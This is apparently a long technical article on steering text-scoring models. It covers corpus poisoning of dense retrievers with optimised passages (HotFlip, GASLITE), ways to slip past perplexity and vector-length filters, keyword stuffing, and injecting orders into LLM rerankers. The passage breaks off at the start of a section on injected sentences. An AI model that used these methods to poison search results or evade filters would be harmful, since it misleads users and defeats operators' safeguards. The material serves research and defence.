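# Can adversarial text steer embedders, rerankers and classifiers?

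## How scoring models read text, and what it means to steer one

A scoring model is a machine-learning model that takes in text and returns a vector, a score or a label. Search engines use scoring models to find and order documents, mail providers use them to catch spam, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen the inputs and outputs of a large language model (LLM), which, unlike a scoring model, generates text. Much of the text that scoring models read comes from strangers, some of whom try to get a particular result. Such attempts are older than the current models. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces research on fooling spam filters back to 2004.

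Suppose a customer asks a shop's website, "Can I return headphones after opening the box?" An embedding model, or embedder, turns the question into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers, say), and a search component fetches the ten documents whose vectors are closest to it. The documents are a mix of help pages, product descriptions, reviews and forum posts. A reranker scores each of the ten against the question and keeps the best five. A classifier checks those five and removes spam and abuse. The remaining documents go to an LLM, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Real systems are often much larger. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage that picks several hundred or several thousand candidates out of millions or billions.

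| Stage | Text that goes in | Who can write it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder, ahead of time | Every document in the collection | Shop staff, suppliers, reviewers, forum members | One vector per document |
| Embedder, at question time | The question | The customer | One vector |
| Reranker | The question and ten documents | The customer and all document authors | An order |
| Classifier | Five documents | All document authors | A label for each |
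| LLM | The shop's instructions, the question, the surviving documents | All of the above | The answer |

A forum member can therefore get four models to process one post without breaking into any system. But the post has to do well at each stage to reach the customer. If the embedder places it far from the question, none of the later models processes it.

### From text to a number

The plainest way to score a document involves no neural network at all. BM25, a word-counting formula from the 1990s, gives document $D$ this score for query $Q$:

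$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is large for rare words and small for common ones. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly further repetition stops raising the score, and $b$ controls how much long documents are penalized. With $k_1=1.2$ and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two by about 1.4, and ten by about 2. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. BM25 ignores word order and cannot follow an instruction, so it is a useful baseline. If a planted sentence lifts a page as much under BM25 as under a neural model, the words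 that sentence shares with the query are enough to explain the effect.

Dense retrievers replace the counts with vectors. They use a bi-encoder, which runs the query and the document through a network separately, giving vectors $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, and compares the two by dot product or cosine similarity:

$$s(q,d)=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s(q,d)=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

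The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths and directions, while cosine similarity depends only on direction and ranges from −1 to 1. Since $\mathbf{d}$ does not depend on the query, the shop can compute all its document vectors in advance, which makes the method fast enough for a whole collection. A hostile page therefore gets a single vector, fixed before the customer asks anything, and the attacker needs that vector to lie near the vectors of later queries.

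A cross-encoder takes the query and document together as one sequence, so every word of the query can affect how the network processes every word of the document. The network produces a vector $\mathbf{z}$ for the pair, and a last layer turns it into one relevance score, $s=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b$, where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. This improves rankings but requires a full run of the network for every document, so engineers use cross-encoders to rerank short lists and faster methods to search large collections.

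Many classifiers have the same last layer. A spam filter computes $p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and labels the message spam if $p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. An attacker only has to get the message below that threshold, whereas a page has to beat every competitor to top a ranking. If $\tau=0.5$, a message at 0.51 gets through by dropping to 0.49.

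Some rerankers are LLMs that an engineer has prompted to rank documents. The prompt contains the query and a set of numbered documents, the model writes out the numbers in order of relevance, and the pipeline uses that text only as a ranking. An LLM reranker is therefore used like the other scoring models, but it works differently. It follows a written instruction, and documents written by strangers are in the same prompt as that instruction.

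### What training puts into the score

Nearly all current scoring models are transformers, networks that give each word or piece of a word a vector and repeatedly update it with information from other words. They come in three families, which differ in which other words can influence a word's vector and in the training task used during pretraining (the long first phase of training, on unlabelled text).

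An encoder such as BERT lets every word draw on the words to its left and right. It is trained to restore missing words, as in "Customers may ___ headphones within 30 days." A decoder such as GPT or Llama lets each word draw only on the words before it, and is trained to predict the next word. T5 is an encoder-decoder. In training, its encoder reads a text with spans removed, and its decoder writes the missing spans. An encoder produces a vector for a text fairly directly. Engineers usually have to adapt a decoder to get one, for instance by letting words draw on later words too. A common way to rerank with T5 is to treat the task as writing one word and use that word's probability as the score.

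None of these exercises rewards a model for doing as it is told. Neither does the next step for most embedders, contrastive fine-tuning, in which the model learns to place a query nearer to a relevant document $d^+$ than to irrelevant ones $d^-$. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/T}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/T}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how much small differences matter. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a retriever with one relevant passage against seven irrelevant ones per query and $T=0.01$. At that setting a gap of 0.02 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two passages by about 7.

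The loss rewards any feature that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones in the training data, whether or not a person would call it relevance. One such feature is word overlap with the query. To keep overlap alone from being enough, trainers often use passages that BM25 ranks highly but nobody has marked as relevant as their irrelevant examples.

Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and responses, and it rewards a model for following instructions. LLM rerankers have usually been through it, while a classic BERT spam filter has not. Embedders built from decoder LLMs are a growing group that falls in between, and Xu and colleagues report that they dominate the common benchmarks. Many of them accept a written instruction alongside the query, and one of them, GritLM, was trained to embed and generate text in the same run. You therefore cannot tell whether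 a model was trained to follow instructions just from knowing that it is an embedder.

### Three kinds of steering

Steering a scoring model means using its input text to change its output in a chosen direction. At least three different mechanisms can make this work.

The attacker may be exploiting a numerical weakness. Given the model's weights, a program can estimate which swap of a word or word piece at each position in a text would raise the score most, make the best swap, and repeat. The resulting text can rank well but read as gibberish, because the search optimizes only the score.

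The model may instead show a cue response, in which it scores text higher for containing words associated with high scores in its training data, regardless of what the surrounding sentence means. Repeating the customer's question at the top of an unrelated page is an attempt to trigger this response.

The last of the three is instruction following, where the planted text contains an order and the model carries it out. This is the most worrying for a defender, because the attacker can order anything the model is able to do. A cue can lift the attacker's own page, but an order inside an LLM reranker's prompt might also push a competitor's page to the bottom.

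From a single result, cue response and instruction following look the same. Someone plants "Rank this page first" in a page, the score goes up, and it is tempting to conclude that the model obeyed. But the sentence also contains the words "rank", "page" and "first", any of which might raise the score by itself. So the experimenter also plants the negation, "Do not rank this page first." Call the page's score $s_0$ without any planted sentence, $s_+$ with the order and $s_-$ with the negated order. Then

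$$c=\frac{s_++s_-}{2}-s_0,\qquad r=\frac{s_+-s_-}{2}$$

split the effect into a part $c$ that both sentences share and a part $r$ that reverses with the meaning. Take some invented numbers, with $s_0=0.40$ and $s_+=0.55$. If $s_-$ comes out at 0.52, then $c=0.135$ and $r=0.015$, and nearly the whole effect is cue response. If $s_-$ is 0.22, then $c=-0.015$ and $r=0.165$, which is what obedience would look like. The score moves up for the order and down for its negation only when $r$ is larger than $c$ in absolute size. (The cue pattern does occur in practice: adding "relevant: false" to a passage can raise its score.)

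Retrieval researchers ran into the same ambiguity with the honest instructions that users attach to queries. *FollowIR* (2024) introduced p-MRR, a measure that compares a document's rank before and after someone alters the instruction. It runs from −1 (the rank moved the wrong way) to 1 (the right way), with 0 meaning no change. *mFollowIR* (2025) explains that such a measure is needed because a retriever can do well on ordinary tests by picking keywords out of the instruction and ignoring what it means.

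The clearest separation so far comes from *When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026), which kept a query and two documents fixed and changed only the instruction attached to the query, so that the right answer switched from one document to the other. Seven neural retrievers got both cases right 98.6% of the time on average when the two instructions named visibly different attributes, such as audience or region. The figure was 92.3% when both instructions contained the same words but swapped which feature to include and which to exclude. It fell to 1.5% when the instructions reversed a relation, such as from "A causes B" to "B causes A", which is below the 6.25% expected from guessing.

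The result was worse than guessing because the same document tended to win both times. The score for each pair again has two parts, a standing preference for one of the documents and a part that depends on the direction of the instruction. Wu and Zhang found that the direction often did affect the score, but too weakly to overturn the preference. A four-billion-parameter reranker did better, at 29.2%. The experiment tested only instructions in the query, which is where training examples put them. It did not test instructions inside a document, where an attacker's would be.

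### The trouble with "not"

The negation test also has a weakness, because many models handle negation badly. A model that misses the word "not" will respond the same way to an order and its negation, even if it does obey orders.

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) measured this with pairs of documents that differ only by a negation, such as a locked box and an unlocked one, and two queries that each match a different document. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking passes 25% of the time, while a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and never passes. Most of the models tested did no better than random. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer systems. Among the bi-encoders, GritLM scored 39% and the rest scored between 6.5% and 22.6%. The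 best cross-encoder scored 65.2%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted as a reranker, scored 77.3%.

Embedders have not clearly improved since. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents so that they supported the opposite of one original claim, which gave about 63,000 pairs. On the pairs it could score, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the original above the edited version 56% of the time, and a Jina embedder did so 52% of the time, with a median gap of 0.01 between the two scores. BM25 ranked the original higher 69% of the time, but it only counts words, so the edits must have changed the counts. LLMs have this problem too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models negated questions, and the models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, for instance naming Madrid as a city that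 is *not* the capital of Spain.

If $s_+$ and $s_-$ rise together, that is therefore only weak evidence against instruction following, unless the experimenter has first checked that the model can process negation. Also, a page in sixth place already complies with "Do not rank this page first", so even a model that follows instructions would not need to move it.

Adding the opposite instruction helps with both problems. Using "first" and "last", each with and without "not", gives four sentences. If the words act as separate cues, "not" should shift the score by roughly the same amount in both pairs. If the model follows instructions, "not" should lower the score next to "first" and raise it next to "last". A neutral sentence of the same length shows how much of the change comes from simply adding text.

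### What the attacker can touch and see

Corpus poisoning means adding hostile documents to the collection that a retriever searches. It does not change the model, so deleting the documents ends the attack. Training-data poisoning means adding hostile examples to the data a model learns from. This changes the model's weights, so deleting the examples afterwards does not remove the effect. In NIST's scheme for predictive models, poisoning happens during training and an attack on a finished model's inputs counts as evasion, so corpus poisoning is closer to evasion despite its name.

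Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, which the swap-by-swap search needs to compute its estimates. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. Many embedders and rerankers are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one a shop uses has its weights without any access to the shop's system. If the guess is wrong, the attacker can still build a text against a similar model and hope that it transfers to the shop's model.

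An attacker who uses cue words or written orders needs none of this, only a guess about what customers will ask or how the model will respond to plain language. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, assume an attacker like this, who adds a single passage to the collection and never touches the weights. Such attackers may be the most common kind. NIST describes an image-based case in which researchers examined 100 adversarial pages that had troubled a commercial phishing detector. They found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of mathematical optimisation.

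### Measuring rankings and attacks

The usual measure of ranking quality is nDCG@10. It adds up the relevance grades of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Averaging over many queries can hide an attack on one of them. If a hostile page pushes the only relevant document from first place to second, nDCG@10 for that query falls from 1 to 0.63, but the average over a hundred queries drops by less than 0.004.

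Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which researchers define for each study. Tamber and colleagues use two definitions. A word-swapping attack on a retriever succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first, while inserting a stray sentence into a relevant passage succeeds if the score rises at all. The definition can affect the success rate more than the choice of model does. In one of Tamber and Lin's experiments, passages with a random sentence added at the start ranked first in 2.5% of searches with the embedder BGE-base and in the top five in 34.2%.

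## Computer-optimised passages against embedding search

An attacker who has an embedder's weights can use a program to search for words that will make a page rank higher. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran such a search against five dense retrievers in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Earlier attacks of this kind had made a passage rank higher for one query or a handful. Zhong and colleagues wanted a single passage to rank highly for a broad range of questions, including questions not used in the search.

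One passage of 50 gibberish tokens (words and word pieces) was enough to manipulate search results from Contriever, an open retriever that researchers often test. When added to 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, it appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of new questions.

### Swapping one token at a time

Trying every possible text is hopeless. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, put the number of 30-token texts at about $10^{135}$ for a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. Zhong and colleagues instead adapted HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers that changes one token at a time. Their program starts from a random genuine passage and repeats these steps 5,000 times:

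1. Pick a position in the passage at random.
2. Estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much putting it there would raise the passage's similarity to a batch of 64 sample queries.
3. Try the 100 most promising tokens one by one, running the embedder each time to get the real similarity.
4. Keep the best one if it improves the passage.

Step 2 is the one that needs the weights. Inside the model, every token starts out as a vector. Write $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the vector of the token now at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_v$ for the vector of a possible replacement $v$. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the direction in which a small change to $\mathbf{e}_i$ would raise the similarity fastest. The swap then changes the similarity by roughly

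$$\Delta\approx(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_i)\cdot\mathbf{g}_i$$

One backward pass through the network gives $\mathbf{g}_i$, and one matrix multiplication then gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary.

The estimate is crude because replacing a token is not a small change. Su and colleagues found that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time, so the program has to check its candidates in step 3. They also drew the candidates from all positions at once instead of from one random position. With one planted passage against the retriever ANCE, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, to 80.9%. But they tested on samples of 10,000 passages, where a planted passage has far fewer rivals than in a collection of millions.

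### Aiming at the average query

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, derive step by step what a search for such passages should aim for, then build their attack, GASLITE, on that target.

Suppose the attacker can add one passage, with vector $\mathbf{p}$, and has a sample $Q$ of the queries that people are likely to ask. For each query $q$, let $\varepsilon_q$ be the score of the document now in tenth place. The planted passage reaches the top ten if it scores higher than that, so the attacker wants to maximize the share of queries for which it does:

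$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}>\varepsilon_q\right]$$

An attacker who cannot see the collection does not know $\varepsilon_q$. The count also moves in jumps. Most single swaps leave it exactly where it was, so it has no useful gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore drop the thresholds and maximize the average score, which simplifies because the dot product is linear:

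$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}=\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{q}\right)\cdot\mathbf{p}=\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

A thousand queries collapse into one target vector, $\bar{\mathbf{q}}$, which the attacker computes once.

This shortcut can fail because a passage with a higher average score may reach the top ten less often. If the tenth-placed document scores 0.82 for every query, a passage that always scores 0.80 never reaches the top ten, while one that scores 0.95 for half the queries and 0.30 for the rest does so half the time, despite its lower average. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, though, the average score and the top-ten rate rose together as the search ran.

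Two dimensions are enough to see why the average is a good place to be. Say customers of the shop ask two questions, A and B, whose vectors point 20 degrees to either side of their average. The shop has a help page for each question, 35 degrees from its own question and on the far side from the other one. The attacker's passage points straight along the average. The cosine similarities are:

| | Question A | Question B |
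|---|---|---|
| Attacker's passage | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Help page for A | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Help page for B | 0.26 | 0.82 |

The attacker's passage wins both searches, and it need not answer either question.

There is a limit to how many questions one passage can cover this way. If all vectors have length 1, the best passage points exactly along $\bar{\mathbf{q}}$, and its average similarity to the queries equals the length of $\bar{\mathbf{q}}$. For $n$ queries whose average cosine similarity to one another is $\rho$, that length is

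$$|\bar{\mathbf{q}}|=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

For A and B, $\rho=\cos 40^\circ\approx0.77$, which again gives 0.94. With a single known query the length is 1, so a passage could in principle match it perfectly. With a thousand queries, the length is about 0.77 if they share a subject and $\rho=0.6$, but only about 0.23 if they are unrelated and $\rho=0.05$, and nearly any genuine answer will score higher than 0.23.

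An attacker targeting varied queries therefore has to split them into groups and write one passage for each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. They use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead, as Zhong and colleagues had done.

### What HotFlip achieved, and a rerun

Averaging also makes the attack much faster. Zhong and colleagues computed similarities and gradients separately for each query. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran their code, which took about four hours per passage on one graphics processor. Averaging each batch of queries first cut this to 15 minutes, with similar success.

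The rerun mostly confirmed the 2023 results. The table gives the percentage of new Wikipedia questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. DPR-nq and DPR-mul are two versions of an early dense retriever, and Contriever-ms is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries.

| Retriever | 1 passage, Zhong and colleagues | 1 passage, Li and colleagues | 50 passages, Zhong and colleagues | 50 passages, Li and colleagues |
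|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Contriever-ms is the exception. All six figures that Li and colleagues reran for this model came out higher than in the 2023 paper, including 95.3% against 34.9% for 50 passages on MS MARCO, which makes the retriever look considerably more vulnerable. They suspect a typo in the original figures, but one mistyped number would not explain why all six differ.

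By planting 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues achieved an attack success rate of at least 50% against every retriever in the table. They also tested passages that began with a fixed conspiracy claim, followed by optimised tokens. With ten such passages, the attack reached Contriever's top 20 for 59.6% of questions, down from 98.1% without the claim.

The passages also worked surprisingly well on other subjects. Fifty passages that Zhong and colleagues had optimised for Contriever on Wikipedia questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. In the 2025 rerun, Li and colleagues used no sample queries and instead optimised passages to match the average document embedding. Adding passages equal to 0.01% of the collection gave success rates above 80% with Contriever and Contriever-ms on two small collections. One of these contains 8,674 arguments,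 so 0.01% is a single passage. The same method had little effect on the DPR models or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

### GASLITE and its three attackers

Ben-Tov and Sharif thought that earlier tests had set attackers goals that were too easy or were the wrong ones. Some tests targeted one known query and others targeted all queries, but someone promoting a product or smearing a public figure usually wants to target whatever people ask about that subject. The passage also has to carry the attacker's message, so GASLITE keeps the message fixed, appends a 100-token trigger and optimises only the trigger.

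GASLITE's search is a more thorough version of HotFlip. It averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the trigger, which makes the estimates more reliable, and it uses each gradient to replace tokens at up to 20 positions. When an attacker submits the text, the embedder splits it into tokens again, and these may differ from the ones the program chose, for instance because two neighbouring pieces merge. GASLITE therefore discards any candidate whose tokens change in this step. Leaving out any one of these three improvements lowered the attack's success by 5–16%.

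The tests covered nine retrievers and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. The attacker had the retriever's weights but could not see the collection.

When GASLITE targeted one known query at a time, its passage ranked first for all 50 test queries with all nine retrievers. For comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the message alone and the message followed by the query, a trick known as stuffing. This table shows the results for five of the retrievers. Each cell gives the passage's average similarity to the query, then the percentage of times it reached the top ten.

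| Retriever | Similarity measure | Message alone | Message and stuffing | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 0.69 (0%) | 0.88 (59%) | 0.97 (100%) |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.02 (0%) | 0.62 (33%) | 0.97 (100%) |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.17 (0%) | 0.64 (90%) | 0.83 (100%) |
| Contriever | Dot product | 0.46 (0%) | 1.41 (96%) | 3.45 (100%) |
| ANCE | Dot product | 698.4 (0%) | 710.1 (31%) | 719.2 (100%) |

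The HotFlip attack of 2023 did worse than stuffing on some models. With E5, its passages reached the top ten for only 35% of queries, mainly because of the token problem.

The middle case matters most in practice. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, gave the attacker half of the MS MARCO queries about each, and tested on the other half. The attacker planted ten passages, or about 0.0001% of the collection. With six of the nine retrievers, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, on average over the eight subjects. With all nine, nearly every query had at least one in its top 100. Stuffing mostly failed because the attacker didn't know the exact wording of the test queries.

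Targeting arbitrary queries is much harder for an attacker, as the formula for $|\bar{\mathbf{q}}|$ suggests. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave such an attacker 25,000 assorted queries. A single passage had no effect, but with most retrievers a set of 100 passages reached the top ten for 5–20% of new queries.

To test whether a better search for adversarial text could do more, the GASLITE paper skipped the text and inserted vectors that lay exactly on the average query vectors. For single-subject attacks, GASLITE's real passages already achieved most of what these ideal vectors did. The attacker is therefore limited mostly by how spread out the queries are, not by the difficulty of finding the right words.

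They also reused ten of their Harry Potter passages, unchanged, in OpenWebUI, a chat application that lets users search their own documents. They loaded all seven books and hid the passages in the first one. The application split the text into its own chunks, which often joined a planted passage to ordinary text. Even so, it gave its LLM at least one planted passage among the three search results for 65% of 20 test questions, compared with 5% for the message alone. The LLM's answer turned negative about Harry Potter in 35% of cases.

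In a second trial, the researchers invented a phone brand and added ten advertisements for it to the 8.8 million passages, along with 200 new passages promoting real brands. The plain advertisements never reached the top ten search results. The optimised ones reached the top ten for 76% of unseen questions from phone buyers, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone, which already appeared in about 115,000 passages.

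### Why some embedders are easier targets

With a dot product, an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. In Li and colleagues' 2025 rerun, the Contriever vectors of ordinary passages in one collection had an average length of 1.69, while those of the planted passages averaged 8.51, about five times as long. A vector that long can score highly without pointing close to the query. In the example of the two help pages, a planted passage whose vector is five times as long as the others would still outrank the right page at an angle of 80 degrees from the query, since $5\times\cos80^\circ\approx0.87$ and the right page scores 0.82. This extra length probably also explains why Contriever passages carried over from Wikipedia to finance.

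Models that use a dot product vary widely in how vulnerable they are. All five retrievers in Zhong and colleagues' test use one, and the results for a single passage ranged from 0% to 84%. The attacker also needs to find text that produces a long vector, and in some models the choice of text can't lengthen the vector much. Under Dragon+, the vectors of planted passages had an average length of 70.87, compared with 65.65 for ordinary passages. Nobody has explained why the models differ.

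With cosine similarity, the attacker can only exploit a vector's direction. Here Ben-Tov and Sharif point to anisotropy, or crowding, in which an embedder places all texts in roughly the same region. If 768-dimensional vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two random texts would have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. MiniLM comes close to this, with an average similarity of 0.02 between the attacker's message and an unrelated query. For E5 the average was 0.69, and E5 was consistently easier to attack.

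The formula for $|\bar{\mathbf{q}}|$ suggests a reason. If even unrelated queries have a cosine similarity of 0.7, one passage can reach an average similarity of 0.84 across all of them, compared with only 0.14 if the queries have a similarity of 0.02. Crowding also raises the scores of genuine documents, so 0.84 may still not be enough, but the remaining gap is much smaller.

So far, the link between crowding and successful poisoning is only a correlation. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, ran HotFlip against eight newer and older retrievers. After excluding Contriever because of its long vectors, they found a strong link on MS MARCO ($r=0.91$), but with only seven models, and no reliable link on their other two datasets. They then trained a small embedder to spread its vectors out, which cut the average similarity between documents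 from 0.80 to 0.14. This did not make it more stable when they reworded or misspelled the queries. They did not repeat the poisoning attack on this embedder, which would have tested whether crowding makes poisoning easier.

The same 2026 study found Contriever far more vulnerable than three other embedders. Fifty planted passages reached the top 20 for 94.8% of Wikipedia questions with Contriever, 21.2% with BGE-M3, 5.2% with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder and 0% with GTE, which is also built on an LLM. Contriever scores passages by dot product, which rewards long vectors, and attackers can easily lengthen its vectors. It was also not trained on MS MARCO, so tests on that dataset take it outside its training data. Even plain stuffing works on it when the attacker knows only the subject. Researchers still use it to test attacks and defences, and *RAGPart & RAGMask*, a 2025 paper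 on defences, includes it among its four retrievers. Attacks that succeed on Contriever may do little against other embedders, and a defence may protect it only by dealing with its long vectors.

Newer embedders are not necessarily safe. The 2026 figures come from HotFlip attacks that target all kinds of questions. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 embedder, it again succeeded every time it targeted a single known query. For queries on one subject, that model was about as easy to attack as the average of the nine models they originally tested. Nobody seems to have run GASLITE on the GTE model on which HotFlip failed.

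### Does the attacker need the weights?

Passages that work on one retriever almost never work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and no successes between different families. In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues tried every pairing of their eight retrievers, and every success rate was below 1%.

The attacker has to know which embedder a shop uses, but that can be easy to find out. OpenWebUI, for instance, uses the freely available MiniLM by default. Keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent attacks. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked a closed OpenAI embedder with a random search that needs only the vectors the service returns. Ten passages reached the top ten results for most unseen queries about Harry Potter.

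### Filtering out gibberish and long vectors

Most of these passages look nothing like normal writing, so an obvious defence is to remove text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for a jumble of tokens. Zhong and colleagues scored passages by their average log-probability under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. This score carries the same information as perplexity, and it separated their planted passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

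That result assumes an attacker who does not know about the filter. Ben-Tov and Sharif set a filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so that it would never remove one, and the filter worked against ordinary GASLITE passages. They then tried three versions of the attack. One added GPT-2's perplexity to the quantity that the search optimises, another chose only from tokens with high probability under GPT-2, and the third cut the trigger from 100 tokens to 10. With E5, all three got past the filter and kept most of the attack's success. A stricter filter would catch more of them but would also delete genuine pages with odd wording, such as parts lists.

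Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025) achieve low perplexity another way in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*. They start from a document that already ranks well and look for nonsense with nearly the same embedding. They first train a model to turn an embedder's token vectors back into text, which it does with about 99% accuracy for most of the embedders they tried. For each target document, they then train a small network to shift the vectors, rewarding it for keeping them close to the originals and for making them decode into different words. Because the search moves vectors smoothly and only then converts them into text, it avoids HotFlip's token-by-token swapping. It also needs no sample queries.

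They compared their method with HotFlip on six datasets, using a retriever called SimLM. Their method was about four times as fast, and its passages had perplexities between 159 and 522, while HotFlip's ranged from about 6,000 to 59,000. In a test on one dataset, a perplexity filter barely separated their passages from genuine ones. Their passages reached the top ten less often than HotFlip's on all six datasets (43% against 68% on one of them), though they call the two methods comparable in strength. Their method produces meaningless text by design, so it can fill search results with junk but cannot deliver a message as GASLITE does.

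Paraphrasing is another simple defence. *RAGPart & RAGMask* uses it as a baseline, on the reasoning that rewriting a document before indexing can break up carefully chosen tokens. Attackers can also plan for defences other than perplexity filters. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites benchmark results in which many current defences were less effective against attacks adapted to them.

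Defences against long vectors have held up better. Zhong and colleagues tried clipping, which shortens any passage vector longer than a limit $\alpha$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{clipped}}=\mathbf{p}\cdot\frac{\min(|\mathbf{p}|,\alpha)}{|\mathbf{p}|}$$

With Contriever and $\alpha=1.75$, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%. The share of ordinary searches that found a correct passage in the top 20 also fell, from 56.7% to 53.4%. The attacker had optimised the passages for the unclipped model, so the test does not show what an attacker who knew about the clipping could do.

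Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an attacker who knows about a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than that of every genuine passage. They added a penalty for vector length to GASLITE and attacked Contriever-ms. At least one adversarial passage then got through the filter and into the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for older methods. Without a filter, GASLITE succeeds every time against this model with a single passage. So the filter removes most of the danger even when the attacker expects it. It does nothing for models that use cosine similarity, because GASLITE attacks those through vector direction alone.

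### Are the passages saying anything to the model?

Some optimised passages contain words related to the questions they target. One that Zhong and colleagues' program built for a group of basketball questions contained "rookie", "bulls" and "russell", the last two being a famous team and a famous player. Such words presumably account for some of the similarity, but they cannot account for most of it. When Zhong and colleagues ranked the same collection with BM25, which scores only shared words, none of 50 passages optimised for Contriever reached the top 20 for any question. Optimising directly against BM25 also failed, producing passages such as "what" repeated 50 times, which score poorly under BM25.

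The failure to transfer is further evidence that the passages depend on how one particular set of weights turns tokens into numbers, which is a numerical weakness in the sense used earlier. If they worked through their meaning, or through words generally associated with the topic, they should also work at least somewhat on other retrievers trained for the same job.

These attacks also show no sign of a model following an order. They maximize $\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{p}$, which has no term for what the passage asks for. GASLITE's message could be an insult, an advertisement or a command to the LLM at the end of the pipeline, and the trigger would still be optimized for the same quantity. None of these experiments tested an order to the embedder against its negation, so they cannot rule out that some embedder would respond to one. They do show that an attacker can take over an embedder's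 rankings without giving it an order.

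## Query words and irrelevant sentences added to search passages

Website owners were fooling search engines long before anyone ranked pages with neural networks. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* defines web spamming as an attempt to get pages ranked higher than they deserve. One of the oldest methods is keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with words people are likely to search for. It works on any ranking formula that counts words, although BM25 limits how much repetition can raise a page's score.

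Tamber and Lin tested whether the same trick works on neural models. Their black-box attacker only has to add text to a passage and get that passage into the collection.

### What they pasted, and into what

In query injection, the attacker copies the user's whole query into an unrelated passage. Keyword injection does the same but leaves out common words such as "the" and "is". In sentence injection, the attacker adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that already answers the query.

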